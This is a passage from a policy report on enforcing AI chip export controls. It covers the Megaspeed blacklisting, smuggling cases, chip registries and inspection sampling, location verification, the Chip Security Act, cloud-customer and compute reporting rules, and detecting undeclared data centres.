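BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to CNA, or 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). Three are Singaporean: Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata and Alibaba's Apex. The others are Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia, Megaspeed (Thailand), and PT Megaspeed International. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* explains that BIS initially listed PT Megaspeed, an Indonesian company, under Malaysia.

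The US blacklisted the companies, citing a "significant risk" that they would be involved in diverting advanced computing hardware. That is a much lower standard than proof of a crime. The US Justice Department has an open criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

Landlords reacted quickly, even though a foreign blacklist does not bind them the way it binds a chip seller. Malaysia advised its data-centre operators not to host or serve the seven companies. DayOne, a Singaporean operator that leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix, told its lenders it would end the relationship within 90 days, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*. DayOne wants to sell shares in the United States, so it had a strong commercial reason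 to comply.

However, the listing came more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Although a blacklist can block further purchases, it does not recover the chips a company already has.

### Prosecutions and enforcement

The largest prosecution so far concerns Supermicro. By April 2026 the Justice Department had indicted several of its employees and arrested an executive. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China through brokers. They also allege that this company lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying. An inspector who compared its orders with its buildings could have noticed the mismatch without knowing anything about the final customer. BIS put a hold on shipments to the company, but Epoch notes that the public indictment came long afterward.

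Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth $390 million. Epoch's list attributes chips worth the same total, about 15,600 of them, to a man named Li Ming ($140 million) and a company called Aperia ($250 million). Two American cases are smaller, with about 1,600 chips for ALX Solutions and about 400 for Janford Realtor.

Most of this is still allegation. Epoch's list covers roughly 157,000 chips and links only 1,776 of them (about 1%) to a plea deal, all H100s in the Hao Global case.

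Smugglers can also make far more than the government spends on catching them. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS's annual enforcement budget is $55 million. The White House asked Congress to raise the agency's whole budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. CNAS argues that the extra funding would pay for itself, because several known cases from 2024 could each have brought a penalty of more than $200 million.

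Hiring more investigators would help less where the obstacle is political. Before the Megaspeed listing, the Commerce Department had not added any entities to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the government had held off blacklisting more than 100 companies it had flagged as security risks, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

Investigators in different countries also have trouble getting evidence from one another. Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since at least October 2025. In November 2026, Singaporean officials said the FBI and the Justice Department had given only "limited" help despite repeated requests. The same week, Malaysia's prime minister said his country had received no formal request about the case from Singapore or the United States.

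## Chip registries and location checks

Bloomberg could not trace the Shanghai rack past Gigabyte because no public record showed who bought it next. A chip registry would fill that gap by listing every chip and requiring each holder to update the entry when it sells, moves or scraps the chip. The entries are only claims, so an authority also needs ways to check them. It can send inspectors to count chips, or it can use location verification, which estimates where a chip is from how long the chip takes to answer a signed message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think tank study, recommended combining location verification with a central registry.

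### The life of a registry entry

A registry could begin with the test plant's serial numbers. After that, the duty to report would pass to whoever has the chip:

| Event | Who reports it | What goes into the entry | How an inspector can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The test plant | Serial number, model and TPP | Compare the total with memory and packaging records |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer, separately | New owner, its ultimate parent and the date | Look for reports that do not match |
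| Installation | The owner | Building, rack and server | Read the serial number off the machine |
| Move | The owner | Old and new addresses | Check customs records or visit the new address |
| Scrapping | The owner and the recycler | Date and method of destruction | Ask for the remains or the recycler's records |

Suppose a Polish cloud company sells 64 of its chips to a university in Prague. The company reports the sale to the registry, and the university reports the purchase. If only one report arrives, the registry's staff know which two organisations to ask.

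It is harder to check whether a chip has been moved or scrapped, because often only the owner knows. A false report of scrapping does the most damage because it removes the chip from the list that inspectors sample.

Reports to a chip registry are less consistent when many different actors own the chips. A hyperscaler already keeps an inventory of its machines and could send the data automatically, but a small company that buys 32 used chips from a bankrupt competitor may not know that the registry exists.

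### How many chips to check

An inspector can detect missing chips by checking a random sample instead of every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, n randomly picked chips are all present with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 2% missing and 150 checks, that chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%.

Smaller gaps take many more checks to find:

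| Share of chips missing | Missing chips in a fleet of 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 149 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

The size of the fleet hardly affects the number of checks needed, so 150 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. But a small share of a large fleet can be a lot of chips. If an owner of 5 million chips had lost 1,000, enough for a cluster that could train another AlphaFold 2, inspectors would need about 15,000 checks for a 95% chance of noticing.

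The formula also leaves out travel. Checking 150 randomly chosen chips takes one visit if all the chips are in one hall, but about 130 visits if the chips are spread evenly across 500 sites. Inspectors might prefer to visit ten sites and check 15 chips at each. But if the missing 2% all came from ten of the 500 sites, inspectors would have only an 18% chance of visiting at least one of those ten.

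All of this assumes the inspector chooses the sample. If the holder chooses it, the holder can present only the chips it still has, and no number of checks will reveal the missing ones. Long notice before a visit causes a similar problem because it gives the holder time to prepare.

A missing chip does not prove smuggling, because repairs and late paperwork can leave registry entries out of date. If 1% of entries are out of date, 150 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one error. At Megaspeed, 50,000 of 136,000 chips were unaccounted for, so ten random checks would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. Finding out why they were missing was harder, and a registry would have helped by requiring an address for each chip beforehand.

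### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification lets an authority check a chip without visiting it. The most widely discussed version, ping-based verification, has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret number held in its hardware, and sends back the reply.
3. The server checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip. Because the challenge is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
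4. The server measures the round-trip time t. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. That is 150 km for each millisecond.

One server can only place the chip somewhere inside a circle, but a second server narrows the area. Suppose the Polish company has registered a chip in Poznań, and a server in Warsaw receives its reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is within 600 km of Warsaw, so it could be in Belarus or the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A server in Berlin then receives a reply after 3 milliseconds, so the chip is also within 450 km of Berlin. This rules out both places, since the city of Kaliningrad is about 530 km from Berlin and Belarus is farther away. The chip could still be in eastern Germany instead of Poznań, but that matters much less for export controls.

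Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, cables seldom run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays make the chip seem further away than it is. A quick reply can therefore show that a chip is near a server, but a slow one may mean either that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

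The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the location check is accurate to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a fifth of a millisecond would cause an error of that size. This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two nearby data centres. If a tenant moved its chips to another hall in the same city, the registry entry would be wrong and the location check would not reveal it.

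IAPS considered timing less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. Timing still depends on the chip's private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies this dependence as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising each chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. The prototype identified up to 100% of chips correctly in small tests, but a registry would need to tell millions of chips apart, which would be much harder.

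A chip also has to be online to respond to a location check. A weapons laboratory may keep its machines off the internet for ordinary security reasons, so its chips would not respond. The authority could notice this only if it had a list of the chips that should have responded.

Even a perfect location check would not identify who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. If Alibaba used Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia remotely, as The New York Times reported, those chips would have passed every location check.

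### Timing compared with visits

CSET compared five ways of locating chips: physical inspections, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes timing. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explains that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria.

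CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of inspections and timing. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. That is a strong result for timing, although it comes from a model, not a field trial. Feldgoise also says timing has serious limitations and recommends supplementing it with inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

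Site visits and timing checks suit different kinds of owner. One visit to a hyperscaler's data hall can cover tens of thousands of chips, but the same effort at a small cloud company may cover a few hundred. Timing checks take about the same effort per chip in either place, so they become more attractive as chips are spread across more owners.

### Operating licences and link limits

Stronger hardware proposals would restrict what a chip can do. In one version, a chip works only while it has a valid operating licence, which may expire on a set date or after a set amount of computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which the licence covers a set amount of computing. Small security blocks across the chip share out this allowance, which shrinks as the chip works. If the allowance were 10²¹ FLOP, an H100-class chip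 running at 40% of its peak speed would use it up in about 29 days and then need a new licence.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add at most 400 million to the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. But the chip's designer would have to build them in, which would take years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Until then, chipmakers will keep selling tens of millions of H100-equivalents a year without such blocks, and buyers could use those chips for years.

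Another proposal puts a separate guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world, in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The processor could count operations or control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari points out that nobody has worked out how much it would slow the chip down.

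Link limits restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to anything outside the group. The slow link can carry a chatbot's answers, but not the constant stream of corrections that chips exchange when training a model together. An authority could impose these limits with minor changes to existing equipment, though it would need physical access to check that they stayed in place.

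Such a limit would hinder training a leading model far more than it would hinder small weapons-relevant jobs. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP in about 23 days. Training AlphaFold 2 took less computation than that, so one group could train a model of its size without help from outside.

The proposals differ greatly in how much they require of chips already in use:

| Measure | Installed chips | Main obstacle |
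|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspections | Need no change | Reports and access from every owner |
| Timing a signed reply | Need a software update, and many older chips lack full support | Protecting the private key |
| Reading existing performance counters | H100s already have them | Engineers designed them for finding faults, not to resist tampering |
| Link limits around a group of chips | Need minor changes | Physical access and continued monitoring |
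| Guarantee processor | May accept one as an addition | No finished product |
| Built-in operating licence | Need replacing with a new design | Years of development and replacement |

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can report where its chips are. In late 2025 it privately demonstrated a feature that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. The closest thing to a public pilot was an early trial by two cloud companies, Lambda and Iren, which gave Nvidia feedback during development, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*.

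A customer installs a small open-source program, or agent, that sends data from its servers to Nvidia's cloud. The agent supports Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that only the two newer generations support attestation, in which the chip uses cryptography to confirm its identity and configuration. A large part of the installed stock therefore lacks the signed evidence that would make its reports more trustworthy.

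Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, was originally optional, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It also promised to continue its own site visits.

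The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia has also not explained how it will verify locations during BIS audits.

These details matter because the customer installs the agent. If the customer also decides which machines run it, they can leave some out of the reports. Nvidia could reduce this problem by comparing the reports with its sales records, but chips that reached a neocloud through several resellers may not appear there under the right name.

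### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga in May 2025, would legally require such checks. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export, according to Congress.wiki. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank.

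The revised version gives the department a year, which looks achievable for the simpler methods. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that governments could introduce in about that time.

The bill also leaves the department a wide choice of methods. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists four:

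- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic certificates from an American company that it controls its chips securely and can account for all of them;
- ping-based location verification;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

These would give very different levels of assurance. A certificate relies on the holder's own count. An audit's value depends on who picks the chips and how much notice the holder gets. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the committee's text calls only for "periodic" audits, when they should be random or at very short notice. The sampling arithmetic supports that objection.

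The Chip Security Act is one of the three chip bills due to go into the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that negotiators made few changes to the three bills, and that the Chip Security Act would require a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The inventory monitoring option could allow a method that CSET considers insufficiently secure.

The bill would do less to trace chips already abroad. The committee's text applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that stays where it is with the same owner would apparently not need a new mechanism, and neither would one that has never left the United States. The bill would make future exports easier to trace but would not produce a register of the world's existing chips.

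### Objections and replies

The chip industry first argued that the technology was not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that approximate tracking of recent chips is impossible. IAPS expected a software-only scheme to be relatively cheap, although its estimate would not cover thousands of site visits.

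Security is a more persistent concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could weaken the systems that depend on the chips, including allied countries' systems. Nvidia took a similar position on kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It said in August 2025 that its chips did not have them and should not, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

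Supporters answer that the bill does not require kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes further and says the bill forbids them. But the passage it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. Under the same passage, the Act could not be used to impose operating licences, because they are designed to stop a chip when they expire.

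This answer does not fully address the Center's concern, because software that only reports a location can still contain flaws. Nvidia has published the agent's code, which lets customers check it for flaws. The company also says the agent cannot disable a chip or change how it runs.

How much a location check affects privacy depends largely on its design. A timing check needs to reveal only a chip's identity and rough position. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy each chip is, how much power it draws and how heavily it uses its memory and links. A cloud company might reasonably accept a timing check but object to sending its supplier this additional data. A law could require the timing check alone.

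False alarms would put more strain on the authority than on the chips' owners. If it tested a million chips each month and 0.1% of the honest ones gave a suspicious result because of network faults or late registry updates, it would have about 1,000 innocent cases to investigate every month. American officials made only 428 visits to check on dual-use exports of all kinds in the three years covered by a 2004 GAO review. Repeating the test would resolve many cases without a visit. Feldgoise makes the more modest claim that location checks produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. On that view, a suspicious result should prompt questions before a penalty.

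Foreign buyers may also distrust chips that report to an American company. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology, and China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. But the CAIS Action Fund argues that verification would let the United States approve more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. That argument is persuasive to a Malaysian cloud company, which now has to wait for a licence for each purchase. It is less persuasive to a government that fears American surveillance and can buy from Huawei, whose chips would be outside the scheme.

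## What data-centre and cloud operators report

Even a complete chip registry would not show who rents the chips or what jobs they run. Cloud and data-centre companies have some of that information, and since 2023 several governments have required them to report parts of it or proposed doing so.

### Site, customer and job reports

A site report gives a data centre's location, who owns the machines, how many chips it holds and how much electricity it uses. The operator or landlord can file it with an energy regulator, an investment ministry or an export-control agency when the site opens and at regular intervals afterwards. Site reports are the easiest kind to check, because inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with a registry and read the electricity meter.

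A customer report names whoever rents the chips and, ideally, the customer's ultimate parent company. A cloud company can report its customers, and a data-centre landlord can report its tenants, but neither can reliably report people it has no contract with. The provider collects the information when a customer opens an account, and some rules let it keep the record until the government asks for it. Officials can check the names against company registers and payment records, although these may lead only to a shell company.

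A job report gives the size and purpose of a computation. For an AI model, the developer usually files it before or soon after the training run. A cloud company can confirm the approximate size because it bills by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour), but it mostly has to rely on what the customer says about the purpose. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own compute figures, without an independent technical way to verify them.

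The main rules and proposals differ in who reports and what they report:

| Rule | Status | Who reports | When and to whom | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for biological data); holders of very large clusters | To the Commerce Department, at first in a survey | Job and site |
| BIS reporting rule under that order | Proposed September 2024 | The same, with biological models left to a separate survey | Every quarter, to BIS | Job and site |
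| US cloud customer-identification rule | Proposed January 2024 | Cloud providers and their foreign resellers | To the Commerce Department, when a foreign customer trains certain large models | Customer and job |
| EU AI Act | Applies to these models since August 2025 | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks, to the European Commission | Job |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety incidents within 15 days, to the state's emergency office | Job |
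| BIS remote-access rule | In force since November 2026 | Exporters supplying American companies in five countries | Every month, to BIS | Site and known end users |
| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | Passed October 2026 | Larger data centres and cloud companies | Incidents, to the digital regulator | Site |
| Malaysia's data-centre bill | Expected in 2027 | Data-centre operators | Timing not announced; to the government | Site and some customers |

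### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose AI models that could pose a serious security risk. It also covered clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second over fast internal connections. BIS sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent reporting rule. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) had four steps:

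1. A company that planned a large enough training run or cluster within the next six months would notify BIS by the next quarterly date. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.
2. BIS would send questions about the company's security, who held the finished model and how it had performed in safety tests.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one.
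4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

Asking about plans makes sense because a large run can be short. A site the size of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days at 40% of peak speed. A report on the previous quarter might arrive months after the run ended.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the proposal's thresholds. A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold of 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second, which is more than 130 times the limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule. The connections between machines also had to carry more than 300 gigabits a second, so different tenants' unconnected machines in the same hall would not count as one cluster. BIS estimated that the reports would take all respondents together about 5,000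 hours a year.

The reporting would have been a light burden, but it would have missed nearly all the smaller holders of computing power. Even the lower threshold for biological models would not have covered a new model like AlphaFold 2.

BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, which also lets the government inspect companies' books and premises. BIS could therefore have checked companies' answers, although the proposal did not set out routine inspections. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, four months after BIS published the proposal. Ansari considers the order useful evidence that governments can run such a reporting scheme, but nobody tested how accurate reports would be from a company that wanted to mislead.

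### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring know-your-customer (KYC) checks in the cloud industry. Mayer Brown (2024) traces the idea to an earlier executive order and to American banks' customer identification programmes. According to the law firm Blank Rome, cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify customers' identities under a written programme and report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help in cyberattacks.

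Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) listed the records that foreign resellers should keep on foreign account holders, including names and addresses, sources of payment, email and telephone details, and the IP addresses from which customers connected, with dates and times. An investigator could use these records to notice, for example, that a customer registered in Singapore always connected from another country.

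The proposed identity checks would have applied however little computing power a customer rented. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes a definition that covers any service on which customers can run their own software, including free trials. The checks would have covered a foreign laboratory renting eight chips, which is below every compute threshold in the table. But a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so small cloud companies would have had a lot of new work checking customers of no interest to the government.

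The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. BIS has since adopted part of the idea in its remote-access rule, which requires chip suppliers to ask foreign data centres about their customer checks.

### The European Union and California

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers must publish information about a new model when they release it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

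Both laws use a compute threshold to decide which developers have duties, but neither gives officials a list of chips or cloud customers. They also do not cover a simulation of airflow around a missile, however much compute it uses, because it does not train an AI model.

A fixed threshold covers more companies as chips improve, as the old supercomputer limits did. A site the size of Colossus 1 could reach the European threshold in about a day. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. This would keep the number of reports manageable but would not address smaller jobs that matter for weapons.

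### Singapore's licences

Some of the newest rules apply to data centres rather than AI models. Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. It requires data centres with at least 3 megawatts of computing equipment to meet energy-efficiency standards and record their performance, according to The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation*. Operators of data centres with at least 10 megawatts must also have security and recovery plans and report certain incidents. Large cloud companies also need a licence.

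About two-thirds of Singapore's roughly 70 data centres will need licences. The regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. The licensing duties concern energy and reliability, so the records will contain little about who uses the chips. A building with enough chips to reach the American remote-access limit could also stay below the 3-megawatt licensing threshold.

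### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia intends to collect information about the chips themselves. Johari Abdul Ghani, the investment, trade and industry minister, announced on 12 November 2026 that data centres would be legally required to disclose how they operate. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were running, and Johari said the government would keep monitoring them after approval. He also said that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026).

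The Business Times lists the items that operators would have to disclose:

- the location of each facility;
- the identities of its operator and hyperscale customers;
- the number of GPUs it imports;
- its electricity use.

Johari later narrowed the plan in a written reply to the newspaper The Star. Operators will have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). This limits paperwork and serves the plan's immediate purpose of showing Washington that restricted chips stay in Malaysia. But the declarations would leave out Huawei chips and ordinary gaming cards. What operators must declare would also change whenever the United States revised its controls, even if their equipment stayed the same.

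The ministry also admitted that it does not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China, but it plans to collect this information under the new requirements. Industry estimates in The Straits Times suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If so, the ministry lacks customer information for about 700 megawatts.

The Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill may become law too late for data centres that need an American licence by 17 February 2027. The Digital Ministry expects to present the bill to parliament that year, if the government approves it. When Johari replied to The Star, the ministry had not yet officially notified operators of the American rule because it was waiting for clarification from Washington.

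It would still be useful for officials to start before most of the capacity exists, because recording chips as they arrive in new buildings is easier than reconstructing years of purchases later. The 117 approved projects could draw about 23.5 gigawatts when complete, according to The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*. That is about 17 times the current 1.4 gigawatts.

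How much the government could verify depends on details it has not announced. US AI chips already need a permit to leave Malaysia, so officials could subtract permitted exports from declared imports. If a site had imported 1,000 chips and exported 200, an inspector should find 800, minus any the operator had scrapped. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that Johari did not say whether operators would report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit. Without visits, the main check would be the electricity figures, and these are too imprecise to show how many chips are present.

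Johari has offered to confirm to American officials which sites hold particular chips. That would be more useful if sites declared serial numbers. Without them, Malaysia could confirm that a site had declared 800 chips, but not that they were the same chips an American exporter had sold to that site.

### What a landlord can know

Malaysia's plan puts the duty to report on data centres, but many of them are colocation operators, which rent space to tenants. The tenants own the machines and sign the contracts with the people who use them, so the operators have no list of those customers to hand over, even if they want to comply.

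Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients and that they previously had no duty to disclose customer information. Tan added that colocation operators in particular may know little about the final users.

YTL, for example, could have reported Speedmatrix, its tenant at its data centre in Johor. It would have needed information from Speedmatrix to report Alibaba, the alleged user, and information from Alibaba to report anyone else. YTL has said that the new American rule does not affect its colocation services.

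A law could address this by requiring every company in the chain to report its direct customers. Contracts could also help. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data-centre owners and lenders to prohibit use and resale by companies from restricted countries, and to keep the right to audit a customer or cut it off. A large data-centre owner could insist on such terms, but a small one with empty space may accept a tenant that refuses them.

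### Splitting work among providers

Banks have a similar problem with deposits. An American bank must report a cash deposit of more than $10,000. A customer who splits $24,000 into three $8,000 deposits to avoid the report commits an offence called structuring, even if the money is legitimate. If the customer uses three banks, each sees only one deposit, which is below the limit.

Compute structuring means splitting up computing work so that each part stays below a compute threshold, much as people split cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that new training methods make this more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

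Suppose a law requires cloud companies to report any customer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A manufacturing group rents H100s from three of them:

| Provider | Name on the account | H100s rented for 90 days | FLOP at 40% of peak speed | Report required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company | The group | 1,600 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Irish company | The group's Dutch subsidiary | 1,400 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
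| American company | A reseller that serves the group | 1,200 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Total | | 4,200 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Nobody has the total |

All three providers can obey the law without filing anything. One might notice its customer's machines exchanging a lot of data with another cloud, but Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information. A single office with all three providers' records could add up the customer's computing use.

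The total would not prove that all the computing power went into training one model. Companies often use several clouds to get a better price or to protect themselves against outages, and the group could be running three unrelated projects. It would be sensible to ask the group what it had done.

A developer that splits the work keeps its own duties under the EU AI Act and SB 53, because their thresholds apply to the model's total compute, but a breach becomes harder to detect. A dishonest developer could report 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and show the Polish company's bill as evidence, and a regulator would need the other two bills to prove the figure false.

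### What pooled reporting needs

The office that receives the records has to recognise when different names belong to the same customer. In the example, linking the Dutch subsidiary to its parent gives only 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the threshold. The office also has to know whom the reseller serves. Financial regulators already use a 20-character code, the Legal Entity Identifier, to identify companies across borders. Cloud companies could report this code for each customer and its ultimate parent, and resellers could do the same for their own clients.

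The records must also use a common unit and cover the same dates. Chip-hours for each chip model would work, because the office could convert them to FLOP. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a provider would count chip-hours and raise a warning when the count reached set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

Cloud providers and their customers must trust whoever receives the reports. If providers exchanged records directly, Google could learn how much compute Anthropic rents from Amazon and perhaps guess when Anthropic's next model was due. Competitors that know one another's sales can also keep prices high more easily. Each provider should therefore report to a government agency or an independent body that does not share the figures with other providers.

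The recipient also needs strict confidentiality rules, because a list of the world's largest compute users would be valuable to spies and investors. The BIS proposal would have barred the government from publishing companies' answers unless the President decided that withholding them would harm national defence. Tan has called for a secure and confidential reporting system in Malaysia.

The cost to privacy depends mostly on how small a job the office needs to see. To detect work that a customer has split evenly among ten providers, the office needs reports from a tenth of the threshold upwards:

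| Threshold for the whole job (FLOP) | Level at which each provider must report | Smallest customer reported, in H100s rented for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | About 3,250 |
| 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | About 325 |
| 10²³ | 10²² | About 3 |

Pooling looks reasonable for the two higher thresholds. Customers that rent hundreds or thousands of chips for three months are mostly organisations, and they can handle some paperwork. Pooling is much harder to justify for jobs of 10²³ FLOP, the old US threshold for biological models, because a customer with three H100s may be a hospital department or a doctoral student. The office would record a great deal of ordinary research, and chip-hours alone would not help it identify the few jobs related to weapons.

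## Finding undeclared computing sites

An authority can look for an unreported data centre by its cooling and electricity use, the sale and financing of its equipment, and the people who install and run it. All of these are harder to notice when the site is smaller.

### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a substation next to a data hall may supply a neighbouring site, and that substations in hot countries may be indoors. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

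Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres wide, fine enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering 100,000 square kilometres once would cost at least about $1.5 million.

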